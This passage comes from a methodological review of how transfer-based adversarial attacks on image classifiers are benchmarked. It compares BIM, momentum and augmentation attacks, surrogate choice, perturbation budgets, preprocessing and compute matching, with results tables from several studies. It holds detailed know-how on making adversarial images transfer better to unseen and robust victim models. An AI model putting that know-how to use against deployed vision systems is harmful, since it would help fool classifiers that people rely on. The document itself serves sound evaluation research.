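|---|---|---|---|
| SE | DeiT-B | +1.1 | +18.0 |
| PNA | DeiT-B | +3.1 | +16.8 |
| LinBP | ConvNeXt-B | −0.7 | +14.8 |

Someone who tested these three methods only on BIM would probably have dropped them all, possibly because at this small budget BIM's images mostly stop far short of the victim's decision boundary, so a better direction changes few labels. The strong back-end brings many more images close enough to the boundary for the direction to matter.

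The ranking of methods changes most for surrogate training. Li and colleagues tested four such methods on ResNet-50. RFA trains the surrogate on adversarial images, and DRA fine-tunes it so that its gradients better follow the distribution of the training data. LGV collects several versions of the surrogate during extra training at a high learning rate. MoreBayesian fine-tunes the surrogate so that the attacker can draw many slightly different models from it.

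| Surrogate | Success with BIM | Success with the strong back-end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 64.3% |
| RFA | 52.5% | 57.0% |
| DRA | 51.5% | 48.9% |
| LGV | 25.2% | 68.2% |
| MoreBayesian | 36.6% | 72.9% |

RFA and DRA look far better than the other two under BIM, but with the strong back-end they do worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 without retraining. An attacker who chose RFA based on the BIM column would lose 16 points relative to MoreBayesian. The right control for surrogate training is an ordinary surrogate under the same strong attack, because BIM's 12.2% is so low that almost any change looks like a large improvement.

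Some methods contain an augmentation without presenting it as their main idea. VT, the correction inside VMI-FGSM, averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. IR, which changes the loss, averages over copies with patches dropped from the perturbation. TAIG, which replaces the ordinary gradient with an average along a path of images, uses scaling and noise. Li and colleagues gave plain BIM the same augmentations and the same number of gradient computations as each method, and BIM transferred better in all three cases. The averaging therefore probably produces most of the benefit, and the theory offered for each method may have little to do with it. VMI-FGSM's 52.7% in the previous comparison is still a good score to beat, but it is weak evidence that variance tuning explains the improvement.

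### Within a category or in combination?

Benchmark designers disagree about which comparison should come first. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks within a category, because ideas from different categories can work together and comparing them against each other may mislead. They also recommend examining how attacks from different categories combine, though their own benchmark doesn't do this. Zhao and colleagues likewise reduce each attack to its core technique before comparing it with others in its category. Li and colleagues, however, think it could be more reasonable to test transformations and optimisers in combination, and they want new losses and surrogates tested on a strong back-end.

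A comparison within a category helps readers choose between two similar ideas, while a test on a strong back-end shows whether an idea is still worth adding when they already use the others.

Look-ahead momentum helped much more in Zhao and colleagues' tests than in TA-Bench's best combination, which uses four augmentations. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on a ResNet-50 surrogate, look-ahead PI-FGSM beat MI-FGSM by 6.4 points on DenseNet-121, 9.6 on VGG-19 and 10.2 on Inception v3. In TA-Bench's combination, its lead was 0.04 points. The studies used different budgets and numbers of steps, so the augmentations may not account for the whole difference. Still, these results give researchers a reason to prefer PI-FGSM when building a plain momentum attack, but almost no reason to do so if they already use four augmentations.

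Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, a longer version of the 2022 study, that adding DIM or MI-FGSM leaves the ranking within a category largely unchanged. This is compatible with TA-Bench, where FIA falls from a gain of 11.5 points to a loss of 11.7, because they added one well-known attack at a time, while TA-Bench's back-end adds five components at once. A ranking can also stay the same while the gaps nearly disappear. PI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and MI-FGSM finish in that order in TA-Bench too, but within 0.04 points of each other. Nobody in these studies added the components one by one to see where the order starts to change.

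The design of a comparison can change which category of attack looks best. In the 2023 study, attacks that train a generator beat almost everything else. GAPF, for example, fooled ViT on 72.5% of images at a budget of 16/255, compared with 36.9% for DIM. Li and colleagues instead compared generators with their combined back-end, using ResNet-152 as the surrogate for both and a budget of 8/255. The back-end averaged 68.9%, and GAPF, the best generator, averaged 47.1%. GAPF was a point ahead on VGG-19, but on ViT it reached only 14.2%, against the back-end's 50.5%.

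The smaller budget explains part of this reversal. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests at 8/255, GAPF's lead over DIM on ViT shrank to about two points. But they also limited each iterative attack to one technique, while an attacker can combine several. A generator produces the perturbation in one pass, so it can't run on TA-Bench's back-end and can only be compared with other methods as a complete attack. The claim that generators are the strongest transfer attacks available therefore needs a stronger baseline than an iterative attack with a single transformation.

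Researchers can sensibly start by comparing a new idea with others in its category, since this takes less compute and an idea that loses to an older method of the same kind rarely deserves a larger experiment. SE, PNA and LinBP show the risk of relying on BIM for that first test. They can then test the new idea and its closest rival on a strong back-end, along with the back-end alone. If the new idea wins the first comparison but adds nothing in the second, it is still a better method of its kind, but the paper shouldn't claim a stronger attack overall.

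### Baselines for targeted attacks

FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM are poor baselines for a targeted attack. In the 2023 study by Zhao and colleagues, the targeted success of MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM stayed below 3% regardless of the number of steps, while look-ahead PI-FGSM eventually averaged 9.4%. A new attack that reaches 12% would look four times as good as MI-FGSM but only slightly better than PI-FGSM.

Wang and colleagues give targeted attacks 300 steps and untargeted ones ten. Their benchmark includes the Logit attack, which maximises the target class's raw score and averages 14.8%. It is a natural control for a new targeted loss because it adds little to the basic attack. The best targeted loss in the benchmark, CFM, mixes features from clean images into the surrogate's layers during the attack and averages 37.7%.

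Attacks designed for untargeted use also belong in the comparison. Wang and colleagues write that transformations designed for targeted attacks generally outperform untargeted ones, but their own figures don't support this:

| Transformation | Designed for | Targeted success, average |
|---|---|---|
| L2T | Untargeted attacks | 56.6% |
| Everywhere | Targeted attacks | 41.3% |
| OPS | Untargeted attacks | 37.7% |
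| DeCoWA | Untargeted attacks | 23.8% |
| BSR | Untargeted attacks | 23.6% |
| ODI | Targeted attacks | 21.9% |
| STM | Untargeted attacks | 17.6% |
| SU | Targeted attacks | 10.8% |
| IDAA | Targeted attacks | 8.7% |

L2T, which learns a combination of transformations at each step, leads by 15 points. It still leads when the surrogate is left out, averaging 53.0% against 36.4% for Everywhere, a targeted design. A paper that compared a new targeted transformation only with other targeted ones would omit the strongest baseline.

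Untargeted scores don't indicate which attacks to include in a targeted comparison. BFA is the best loss in the untargeted benchmark, at about 71%, but averages 4.3% in the targeted one. A researcher therefore has to test the likely candidates with a target label.

### When BIM alone is enough

BIM is the right control when the claim is about what one change does to a plain iterative attack. For example, I-FGS²M keeps BIM's steps but replaces the sign with weights that depend on the size of each gradient entry. In Wang and colleagues' figures, the weights add 4.0 points on the twelve victims (25.7% against 21.7%), which is good evidence that they help BIM. This comparison doesn't test whether they also help an attack with momentum, and I-FGS²M scores well below MI-FGSM's 33.1%.

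The same reasoning applies to experiments that aren't about finding a better attack. Someone studying how the number of steps affects overfitting, or how a victim's architecture affects transfer, may want an attack with as few components as possible, because momentum and augmentations would add other possible explanations for the result. BIM's low transfer rate is acceptable in such a study if it is high enough for differences to show.

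BIM also sets a minimum that a new attack should beat. FDA, another loss on intermediate layers, has an average success rate of 5.3% on TA-Bench's BIM back-end, while BIM with the ordinary loss averages 8.4%. Zhao and colleagues found a similar failure in a method called AA, which fooled DenseNet-121 on 61.8% of images when plain PGD reached 79.6%. They attribute this to AA's loss, which uses only the features and omits cross-entropy. If these methods had been compared only with other feature losses, readers might not have learned that the plain attacks were better.

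BIM is not a sufficient baseline if the new attack adds anything to BIM besides the component being tested. It therefore cannot be the control for DIM in the 2026 benchmark, where DIM runs on MI-FGSM and so also uses momentum.

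## Fixing the images, models and perturbation budget

The baselines and the new attack have to run on the same images, surrogates and victims, within the same perturbation budget. Copying a baseline's score from another paper doesn't achieve this, even if both papers ran BIM on a ResNet-50 surrogate.

The table gives the settings of five studies. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), which tested attacks on strongly defended models, used the strictest budget.

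| Study | Images | Budget | Steps | BIM's success from ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000, from an ImageNet-compatible set | 16/255 | 10 of 1.6/255 | 21.7% over twelve victims |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,000, from an ImageNet-compatible set | 16/255 | 20 of 4/255 | 76.4% on VGG-16 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 5,000 | 16/255 | Several numbers of steps | 72.7% on VGG-19 (PGD) |
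| Li and colleagues (TA-Bench) | 5,000 that all victims classify correctly | 8/255 | 100 of 1/255 | 12.2% over nine victims |
| Djilani and colleagues | 5,000, the same ones as the RobustBench ranking of defences | 4/255 | 10 of 2/255 | Not run |

Success rates for nominally the same attack on the same surrogate range from 12.2% to 76.4%. Part of the difference comes from the perturbation budget. When Li and colleagues doubled the budget to 16/255, BIM's success rate rose from 12.2% to 23.0%.

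That is close to the 21.7% that Wang and colleagues measured at the same budget, but the two averages cover different victims. Five of the twelve victims in the 2026 benchmark use defences, and leaving those out lowers its figure to 19.6%. The studies also used different images and step settings, so the averages may be close because the effects of several differences happen to cancel.

### Images

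Keeping only the images that every model classifies correctly removes the clean errors, but this filter also changes the sample.

Suppose ten models each classify 80% of images correctly. All ten would be right on 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, of the images if their mistakes were independent, and on 80% if they all failed on the same images. Real models fall somewhere between. The images that all ten get right are the easier ones, which probably lie further from the decision boundaries than average, so I expect attacks to succeed less often on them than on images that only one victim had to get right.

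The filter also makes the sample depend on which victim models are tested. Adding an eleventh model can remove images and so change every earlier score. Li and colleagues report the victims' remaining accuracy instead of a success rate, partly to make it easier to add models later.

A researcher can instead filter the images separately for each victim model. This keeps more images and works for comparing two attacks on one victim, but not for ranking victims, because each is then tested on a different set of images.

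Djilani and colleagues count an attack as successful if the victim's prediction differs from its prediction on the unaltered image. An image that the victim already misclassified therefore counts as a success if the attack moves it to another wrong label, and as a failure if its label stays the same. The resulting rates are not comparable with rates based on the true label.

Filtering with different weights or preprocessing from those used in the test lets back in images that the model misclassifies even without an attack. Another easy mistake is to filter on the outcome of the attack, which exaggerated FGSM's lead over BIM in the 2016 experiments by Kurakin and colleagues.

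Targeted comparisons also need fixed target labels, since some wrong labels are easier to reach than others. The ImageNet-compatible set that Wang and colleagues use comes with a target label for each image.

### Surrogates

ResNet-50 is the usual surrogate and works well with BIM, but TA-Bench shows that a stronger attack transfers better from other architectures. Li and colleagues crafted images on each of ten models and tested them on the other nine, then on fifteen more victim models. The table gives success rates at a budget of 8/255 for BIM and for their strong back-end, which combines four augmentations with momentum.

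| Surrogate | BIM, nine victims | Strong back-end, nine victims | BIM, fifteen further victims | Strong back-end, fifteen further victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 64.3% | 10.1% | 47.6% |
| VGG-19 | 8.8% | 51.7% | 8.9% | 42.9% |
| Inception v3 | 6.3% | 41.4% | 4.8% | 30.3% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 4.5% | 47.0% | 3.6% | 44.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 11.7% | 66.4% | 10.5% | 57.5% |
| ViT-B | 9.7% | 67.3% | 6.8% | 57.9% |
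| DeiT-B | 9.7% | 63.4% | 6.3% | 51.2% |
| BEiT-B | 10.4% | 66.3% | 7.3% | 57.7% |
| Swin-B | 5.2% | 54.8% | 4.1% | 51.3% |
| Mixer-B | 5.6% | 53.4% | 4.1% | 32.6% |

The first five surrogates are convolutional networks and the next four are vision transformers. Mixer-B uses neither convolutions nor attention.

The last two columns are better for comparing surrogates because every surrogate attacks the same fifteen victims. In the first two, each surrogate attacks the nine models other than itself, so the set of victims differs between surrogates. On the shared victims, ResNet-50 nearly matches the best surrogate under BIM but trails it by ten points under the strong back-end. Someone who chose a surrogate using only BIM would therefore have no reason to try ViT-B.

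A method can also help on one surrogate and hurt on another. LinBP raises the strong back-end's success rate by 14.8 points on ConvNeXt-B but lowers it from 47.0% to 9.9% on EfficientNetV2-M. Two papers that each used only one of these surrogates would reach opposite conclusions about LinBP.

Testing every attack on ten surrogates may take too much compute. Three surrogates from different families, such as ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, would still show much of this variation. The baseline needs to run on all three as well. If an attack runs on ViT-B and its baseline on ResNet-50, some of the gain may come from the surrogate rather than the attack.

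### Pretrained weights

An architecture's name isn't enough to identify a model, because ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share one architecture but were trained differently. Under the strong back-end, the success rates of attacks from them differ by up to 7 points on the fifteen further victims. The gap is larger with the transformer method SE, which has a success rate on the original nine victims of 64.1% from ViT-B, 75.3% from BEiT-B and 81.4% from DeiT-B.

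The same problem arises when a library updates its weights. PyTorch's torchvision library, for example, distributes an older and a newer set of ImageNet weights for ResNet-50, trained with different recipes. A published baseline score for the older set is not a control for an attack run on the newer one. The researcher should record the exact weight file for every surrogate and victim, along with each model's accuracy on the unaltered images. A reader who gets a different accuracy on those images then knows that the models or the preprocessing differ.

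### Ordinary victims

The choice of victims can decide which surrogate looks better. Li and colleagues ran the strong back-end together with SGM, a method that favours gradients passing through a network's skip connections, on ResNet-50 and ViT-B. These are the success rates on the eight victims that both surrogates attacked:

| Victim | From ResNet-50 | From ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 97.3% | 71.7% |
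| Inception v3 | 92.1% | 63.6% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 70.6% | 62.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| DeiT-B | 52.4% | 71.2% |
| BEiT-B | 63.2% | 84.4% |
| Swin-B | 52.3% | 76.7% |
| Mixer-B | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| **Average** | 70.1% | 71.4% |

Testing only on VGG-19 and Inception v3 would put ResNet-50 ahead by 27 points, while using only the three transformers would put ViT-B ahead by 21.

The published averages are 68.0% for ResNet-50 and 71.2% for ViT-B, so ViT-B leads by 3.2 points. But each average includes the other surrogate as a victim. On the eight victims they share, ViT-B leads by only 1.3 points, so this experiment weakly supports the paper's advice to prefer transformers as surrogates. The results on the fifteen further victims support that advice better. SGM succeeds there on 60.2% of images with ViT-B as the surrogate and 50.1% with ResNet-50, although eight of the fifteen victims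 are transformers.

It is best to report results separately for each family of victim models, because an overall average depends on how many models of each family the researcher happened to include.

### Surrogates trained on different data

All five studies in the opening table used surrogates and victims trained on ImageNet. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) covers attackers who have to collect their own training data. DUMB stands for dataset source, model architecture and balance (the share of training images in each class). The surrogate can match or differ from the victim on each of these, which gives eight cases.

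They collected photographs for three two-class tasks: bicycles and motorbikes, cats and dogs, and men and women. For each task they built one dataset from Bing image searches and another from Google. They removed duplicates and unsuitable pictures from both in the same way, then kept 10,000 images per dataset, half from each class. With three architectures and four levels of class balance, this led to about 13,000 tests.

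Mismatches in data source, architecture and class balance all reduced the attacks' success. Images from the rarer class also seemed easier to attack than those from the more common one. The drop in success with a different data source is consistent with the 2013 digit experiment, where perturbations transferred less well between networks trained on different halves of the data.

When the surrogate matches the victim in everything, Alecci and colleagues treat the attack as having white-box access to the victim itself. Comparing this case with a surrogate trained on other data therefore changes both the data and whether the attacker has the victim's own gradients. A researcher can isolate the effect of the data by comparing a surrogate trained on the victim's data with one trained on other data, with the same class balance and with both using a different architecture from the victim's.

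One team cleaned both datasets, so their photographs probably differ less than a real attacker's and victim's would. With only two classes, a misclassified image can only get the other label, so the success rates are not comparable with those for 1,000 classes.

Alecci and colleagues also found that simple image transformations effectively fooled the victims. A researcher working with mismatched training data should include one as a control. If blurring or noise fools the victim as often as FGSM does, the surrogate's gradient has added little.

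### Robustly trained victims

Adversarial training greatly reduces transfer from ordinary surrogates. Djilani and colleagues crafted images on an ordinary WideResNet50-2, a wider relative of ResNet-50, and tested them on two ResNet-50 victims, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. They did not run plain FGSM or BIM, so MI-FGSM is the simplest gradient attack in the comparison. These are six of their nine transfer attacks:

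| Attack | Ordinary victim, 4/255 | Robust victim, 4/255 | Ordinary victim, 16/255 | Robust victim, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.8% | 1.5% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| DIM | 71.3% | 1.9% | 94.6% | 12.1% |
| TIM | 43.6% | 2.3% | 83.5% | 15.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 66.8% | 1.7% | 94.8% | 12.7% |
| Admix | 77.9% | 2.5% | 98.3% | 14.2% |
| LGV | 90.1% | 1.3% | 99.7% | 15.2% |

At 4/255, MI-FGSM ranks seventh of the nine attacks on both victims. It trails the best attack by 32 points on the ordinary victim and by 1 point on the robust one. When the victim is robust instead of ordinary, TIM rises from eighth place to second and LGV falls from first to eighth.

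LGV's fall is doubtful, though. It scores 2.9% in another of the paper's tables, at the same budget and on what appears to be the same robust network, which would make it the best of the nine. When all the scores are this low, the ranking can change from run to run.

The scores are lower still on the strongest defences. On a Swin-L transformer trained with adversarial images and heavy data augmentation, MI-FGSM succeeds on 0.56% of images and VMI-FGSM on 0.55%. TIM is the best transfer attack there, at 1.14%, or about 57 images out of 5,000, compared with 28 for MI-FGSM. Scores this low give almost no information about which transfer attack is better. Small perturbations can still fool the model, since AutoAttack, a standard test with full access to the model, succeeds on 26% of images.

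A robust surrogate makes the test more useful. The researchers compared an ordinary and a robustly trained WideResNet-101-2 as surrogates. Across their attacks, two of which also send queries, the robust surrogate raised average success on robust victims by 6.4 points and lowered it on the ordinary ResNet-50 by 35.2 points. The success rate of GHOST, an attack that randomly varies the surrogate's skip connections, rose from 0.5% to 8.2% on the robust Swin-L and fell from 49.4% to 18.0% on the ordinary ResNet-50. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) also found that adversarial images transfer better between models trained with the same strategy.

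Against robust victims, the surrogate can matter more than the attack. Li and colleagues tested three such models at 8/255:

| Surrogate | BIM | Strong back-end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (RFA) | 8.2% | 13.6% |

Plain BIM on the robust surrogate beats the much stronger attack on the ordinary one. Some of each figure may be clean error, since these victim models misclassify 2.8% of images even under the weakest attack in the study. A paper that introduces an attack with a robust surrogate therefore needs to run BIM and MI-FGSM on that surrogate too, or it may attribute the surrogate's contribution to the attack.

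The surrogate also has to stay robust throughout the attack. LGV retrains its surrogate at a high learning rate, and Djilani and colleagues found that this reduced the robust model's accuracy under AutoAttack to 0%. GHOST's variations of the same model kept about 52%. This is probably why LGV gained less from the robust surrogate than GHOST did.

### The perturbation budget

A larger budget raises nearly every score, but it doesn't raise them equally. These are the success rates for four ResNet-50 surrogates under the strong back-end, from Li and colleagues:

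| Surrogate | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3% | 84.7% |
| RFA (adversarially trained) | 57.0% | 90.3% |
| DRA (fine-tuned to follow the data distribution) | 48.9% | 85.3% |
| LGV (several retrained versions) | 68.2% | 89.1% |

RFA is 7 points worse than no retraining at 8/255 but nearly 6 points better at 16/255, where it also overtakes LGV. Whether RFA helps therefore depends on the budget, although Li and colleagues describe their conclusions as consistent across the two budgets apart from one change under BIM. Zheng and colleagues likewise list DRA among the methods that generally need a larger budget to perform well.

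The budget can also reverse the order of two defences. RobustBench ranks one defence, an ensemble of a robust model and an ordinary one, far above an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Djilani and colleagues found that at 4/255, MI-FGSM fooled the ensemble more often than the ResNet-18 (2.0% against 1.3%). They suggest that the ensemble's ordinary model is vulnerable to images made on ordinary surrogates. At 16/255, MI-FGSM fooled the ResNet-18 more often (12.4% against 6.2%).

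No single budget suits every victim. At 16/255, Admix and LGV both fool the ordinary ResNet-50 on more than 98% of images, so a better attack could score only slightly higher. At 4/255, their success rates differ by 12 points. On the robust ResNet-50, however, every attack scores below 3% at 4/255, so the smaller budget reveals little. Reporting results at two budgets, such as 4/255 and 16/255 or 8/255 and 16/255, avoids much of this problem and shows whether the attacks rank the same at both.

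A common programming error is to apply the perturbation budget on the wrong scale. Many ImageNet models subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation of about 0.23. If the attack adds 16/255 after that step, pixel values change by only about 3.6 brightness levels instead of the intended 16. Other models expect inputs from −1 to 1, where 16/255 is 8 levels. If each model includes its own scaling step, every attack can work on pixels from 0 to 1.

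Rounded decimals cause a smaller discrepancy. A budget written as 0.03 looks like 8/255 but is 7.65 levels.

### Preprocessing

A deployed classifier usually resizes and crops an image before classifying it, and an attacker in the transfer setting doesn't know how. Li and colleagues found that earlier papers often skipped this step, feeding the altered image straight to the victim or only resizing it to the right dimensions. In their test of BIM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the victims' average accuracy was 86.16% without their own preprocessing and 87.79% with it. The attack's success rates were therefore 13.8% and 12.2%, so skipping the preprocessing inflated the measured success rate by about an eighth.

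A typical pipeline for a ResNet-50 victim resizes the image to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. If the altered image is already 224 by 224, the crop discards about 23% of its area, along with the perturbation there.

Resizing also weakens fine patterns. If a perturbation alternates between +8 and −8 levels along a row, bilinear resizing, which blends neighbouring pixels, reduces its average size from 8 levels to 4. A perturbation that is +8 across the whole row stays at +8. An attack that produces smoother perturbations could therefore perform better relative to other attacks when images are resized, and a test without resizing would miss this.

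The 1.6-point difference is an average for one attack and one surrogate, although Li and colleagues found a difference in the same direction with others. The effect can be much larger. Djilani and colleagues cite research showing that attacks that query the victim model were seven times less effective when they ignored the preprocessing.

The researcher should use each victim's official preprocessing but keep its details out of the attack. For the surrogate, Li and colleagues recommend resizing the image to the model's default input size without cropping, so that every part of the image receives a gradient.

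### Saving the images

Saving an image rounds its pixel values, which can remove part of the perturbation. A success rate measured on the unrounded values can therefore overstate how well the attack transfers.

Rounding usually has little effect on FGSM and BIM images. If the original pixel values are whole numbers, an FGSM step of 16 levels or BIM steps of 1 level also produce whole numbers, so rounding changes nothing. Ten BIM steps of 1.6 levels can leave a value 12.8 levels from its original, and rounding changes that difference to 13.

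The root-mean-square rounding error is about 0.29 levels. That is 2% of a 16-level FGSM perturbation, but 17% of the 1.7-level average perturbation in the 2013 ostrich examples. Rounding also reverses any change smaller than half a level.

The original image needs rounding too. Shrinking a photograph from 299 to 224 pixels, as Wang and colleagues do, generally produces fractional values. If a value in the resized original is 100.6, a budget of 16 allows 116.6, which rounds to 117 and exceeds the budget by 0.4. Rounding the original value to 101 before the attack prevents this.

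Some conversions to integer pixel values truncate instead of rounding. If the original pixel is 100 and the budget is 16, the lowest allowed value is 84. Floating-point arithmetic may produce 83.99999 instead, which truncates to 83, one level beyond the limit.

A lossless format such as PNG preserves the rounded values, whereas JPEG compression changes them again. The safest test is to save the clean and altered images as PNG files, reload them, check the largest difference between each pair, and pass the reloaded files through the victim model's full preprocessing.

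## Giving every attack the same effort

Two attacks can run for the same number of steps on the same images while one does twenty times as much computing. Many newer attacks average several gradients at every step, so a comparison with ten-step BIM doesn't separate the benefit of the new idea from that of the extra gradients. Researchers can equalise effort by matching iterations, gradient evaluations, input copies or running time. None of these measures captures all of the effort, and the choice can change which attack performs best.

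### Counting gradients

BIM computes one gradient per step, or ten over ten steps. VMI-FGSM computes one gradient at the current image and, with 20 samples, 20 more at random points nearby, for a total of 21 per step and 210 over ten steps. If Admix mixes in 3 other images and makes 5 scaled copies of each mixture, it computes 15 gradients per step, or 150 over ten steps.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Gradients in 10 steps | Full steps that 210 gradients would buy |
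|---|---|---|---|
| BIM or MI-FGSM | 1 | 10 | 210 |
| DIM, one copy | 1 | 10 | 210 |
| DIM, 20 copies | 20 | 200 | 10 |
| Admix, 3 mixed images at 5 scales | 15 | 150 | 14 |
| VMI-FGSM, 20 samples | 21 | 210 | 10 |

BIM need not always run for the 210 steps in the last column when it is compared with VMI-FGSM, since extra steps may be a poor use of the gradients. Ten steps with 21 noisy copies of the image each take the same compute and are probably a stronger baseline, because BIM with noisy copies beat VT, the correction used in VMI-FGSM, when Li and colleagues gave both the same compute.

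Extra gradients are easy to miss when an attack computes them in an inner loop. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie et al., 2025) extends MI-FGSM by computing N gradients in each of T steps. The attack takes each gradient at a random distance from the current image, in the direction given by the signs of the previous gradient. With T = 10 and N = 20, it would count as a ten-step attack but use 200 gradients, while MI-FGSM would use 10. The paper also defines a version that samples at purely random points. This is a better control than MI-FGSM because it uses the same number of gradients, so any difference in results comes from where the attack samples.

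The printed formula can also differ from the code. Zhao and colleagues' formula for look-ahead PI-FGSM needs two gradients per step, one at the look-ahead point and one at the previous image, but code that reuses the last look-ahead gradient needs only one. Counting the backward passes while the attack runs shows how many gradients the code computes.

### What each measure leaves out

| Held equal | Differences that remain |
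|---|---|
| Iterations | Gradients per step, and how soon each attack converges |
| Gradient evaluations | Training before the attack, work done outside the surrogate, and whether the gradients can run in parallel |
| Input copies | The number of steps, and any gradients computed for another purpose |
| Running time | Hardware, batch size and the quality of the code |

Attacks that compute the same number of gradients can take very different amounts of time. VMI-FGSM's 20 samples don't depend on one another, so a graphics card with enough memory can process them together. In Niu and colleagues' attack, each sample depends on the gradient before it, so the card has to process the samples for one image in sequence.

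A gradient count also leaves out computation done before the attack. TTP, a targeted attack, trains a separate generator for each target class, then alters an image in one forward pass without computing gradients. Training may take little compute per image when an attacker uses one target label for a million images, and a great deal when the attacker uses ten labels for ten images. A comparison should therefore report training compute and compute per image separately.

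Some attacks also do a lot of computation outside the surrogate, which counting forward passes alone would miss. ODI, another targeted attack, renders the altered image on a 3D object before computing the gradient. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) compares it with SU, which passes the whole image and a local crop through the surrogate at every step. In the paper's timings, ODI took 2.6 seconds and SU took 2.3.

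TIM can shift the image several times and compute a gradient for each copy, but it usually computes a single gradient and smooths it with a kernel, which approximates the average over many shifts. "TIM with one copy" could therefore mean one random shift or the smoothed gradient.

### Equal input copies

Admix, SIM and VT use several copies by default, but earlier evaluations compared them directly with DIM and TIM at one copy each. Zhao and colleagues measured how much this matters with Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim:

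| Attack | Copies per step | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | 1 | 65.38% |
| VT | 20 | 68.62% |
| DIM | 20 | 76.46% |

VT, the newer attack, looks 3 points better than DIM in the unequal comparison but is 8 points worse in the equal one. All five transformations in the study improved as the number of copies rose from 1 to 5 to 20, so a new transformation with many copies can beat an old one with a single copy even if it is worse at the same number of copies.

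Zhao and colleagues attribute DIM's lead to the diversity of its copies. They measured how much each transformation changes the model's raw score for its top class, and got 0.23 for DIM, 0.0017 for TIM, 0.00039 for SIM, 0.000091 for VT and −0.035 for Admix. These figures fit DIM's first place but fit the rest of the ranking less well. VT changes the score less than SIM does, yet with a ResNet-50 surrogate it transferred better to all four ordinary victims (92.5% against 85.6% on VGG-19, for example). Admix comes last only because its change is negative, and would be second by size alone.

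The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes DIM and a related attack, DEM, which averages the gradients of several copies of the image resized by different factors. DIM averages 49.6% and DEM 68.1%, or 45.6% and 65.5% without the surrogate. The 20-point gap without the surrogate doesn't measure the effect of using several copies alone, because DEM also changes the range of sizes, but it shows that the old idea of resizing can provide a much stronger baseline.

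Using DEM instead of DIM as the baseline changes whether several later attacks count as improvements. Of the fifteen transformations that Wang and colleagues list after DEM, three have a lower published average than DIM, and seven have a lower average than DEM. The four that beat DIM but not DEM are Admix, PAM, US-MM and MFI. A paper that introduced any of these four with single-copy DIM as its strongest baseline would report a gain that DEM, an older multi-copy attack, had already exceeded. The benchmark doesn't equalise the number of gradients, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation their attacks use.

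### Success against the number of steps

Giving every attack the same number of steps can favour some attacks over others. Zhao and colleagues ran three momentum attacks, MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and look-ahead PI-FGSM, for up to 100 steps. All three converged within about ten steps, and further steps sometimes made them less successful against the victim models. The other kinds of iterative attack in the study converged more slowly. A limit of ten steps therefore favours the momentum attacks by stopping the others before they converge, while running every attack for 100 steps can favour the slower ones. In the 2022 version of the study, they advise stopping momentum attacks early.

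The ranking of momentum attacks also depends on when they stop. NI-FGSM had an advantage over PI-FGSM only in the early steps. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of past gradients that set the look-ahead direction from 1 (PI-FGSM) to 100 (NI-FGSM), and the attacks succeeded less often as the number grew.

By contrast, plain BIM's transfer rises with more steps and then levels off, as the earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues found. Momentum's advantage over BIM should therefore look largest in short runs, and two published sets of results partly support this. Both use a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255. Wang and colleagues stop both attacks after ten steps, whereas Zhao and colleagues say they used enough steps for convergence.

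| Victim | Gain of MI-FGSM over BIM at ten steps | Gain when both run to convergence |
|---|---|---|
| VGG (VGG-16 and VGG-19 respectively) | 21.4 points | 5.4 points |
| Inception v3 | 19.7 points | 12.2 points |
| ViT | 7.0 points | 10.2 points |

Zhao and colleagues call their baseline PGD, but it is BIM because their formula starts from the unaltered image. The gain is much smaller on the two convolutional victim models and somewhat larger on ViT. This is only weak evidence about the effect of steps, because the studies also used different images and possibly different weights.

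A curve of success against steps can be misleading if the step size depends on the planned length of the run. With a budget of 16 levels and α = ε/T, a 100-step run moves each value by 0.16 levels per step. By step 10 no value has moved more than 1.6 levels, so the tenth point on the curve is almost useless for judging a ten-step attack, which can use all 16 levels. The researcher should either keep α fixed throughout one long run or run the attack separately for each length, and state which in the caption.

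### Thirty minutes for every attack

Suya and colleagues argue that an attacker has no reason to care about the number of iterations, only about reaching the highest success rate, by a deadline if there is one. They therefore gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of five images, or six minutes per image.

The comparison used eleven iterative attacks with a wide range of running times. Each attacked the same four surrogates together, on 100 images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. At 30 minutes per batch, each attack takes ten hours to process the 100 images. The experiments ran one at a time so that other jobs wouldn't affect the timings.

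The clearest reversal came in targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, between SMI-FGSM and MIDI-FGSM. SMI-FGSM stabilises each gradient with information from different regions of the image, while the name MIDI-FGSM suggests a combination of momentum and DIM. MIDI-FGSM was slightly behind after 100 steps each, but it runs nearly twice as fast and came out ahead when both had equal time. MIDI-FGSM and Admix also had similar results at equal step counts but were much further apart at equal times.

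MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% once it had enough steps, and this still took less time than 40 steps of Admix. SMIMI-FGSM, which adds momentum to SMI-FGSM, gained less, rising from about 75% to about 85%. Stopping both attacks at 40 steps would have left a gap of more than 50 points between them, mostly because MIDI-FGSM was stopped too early.

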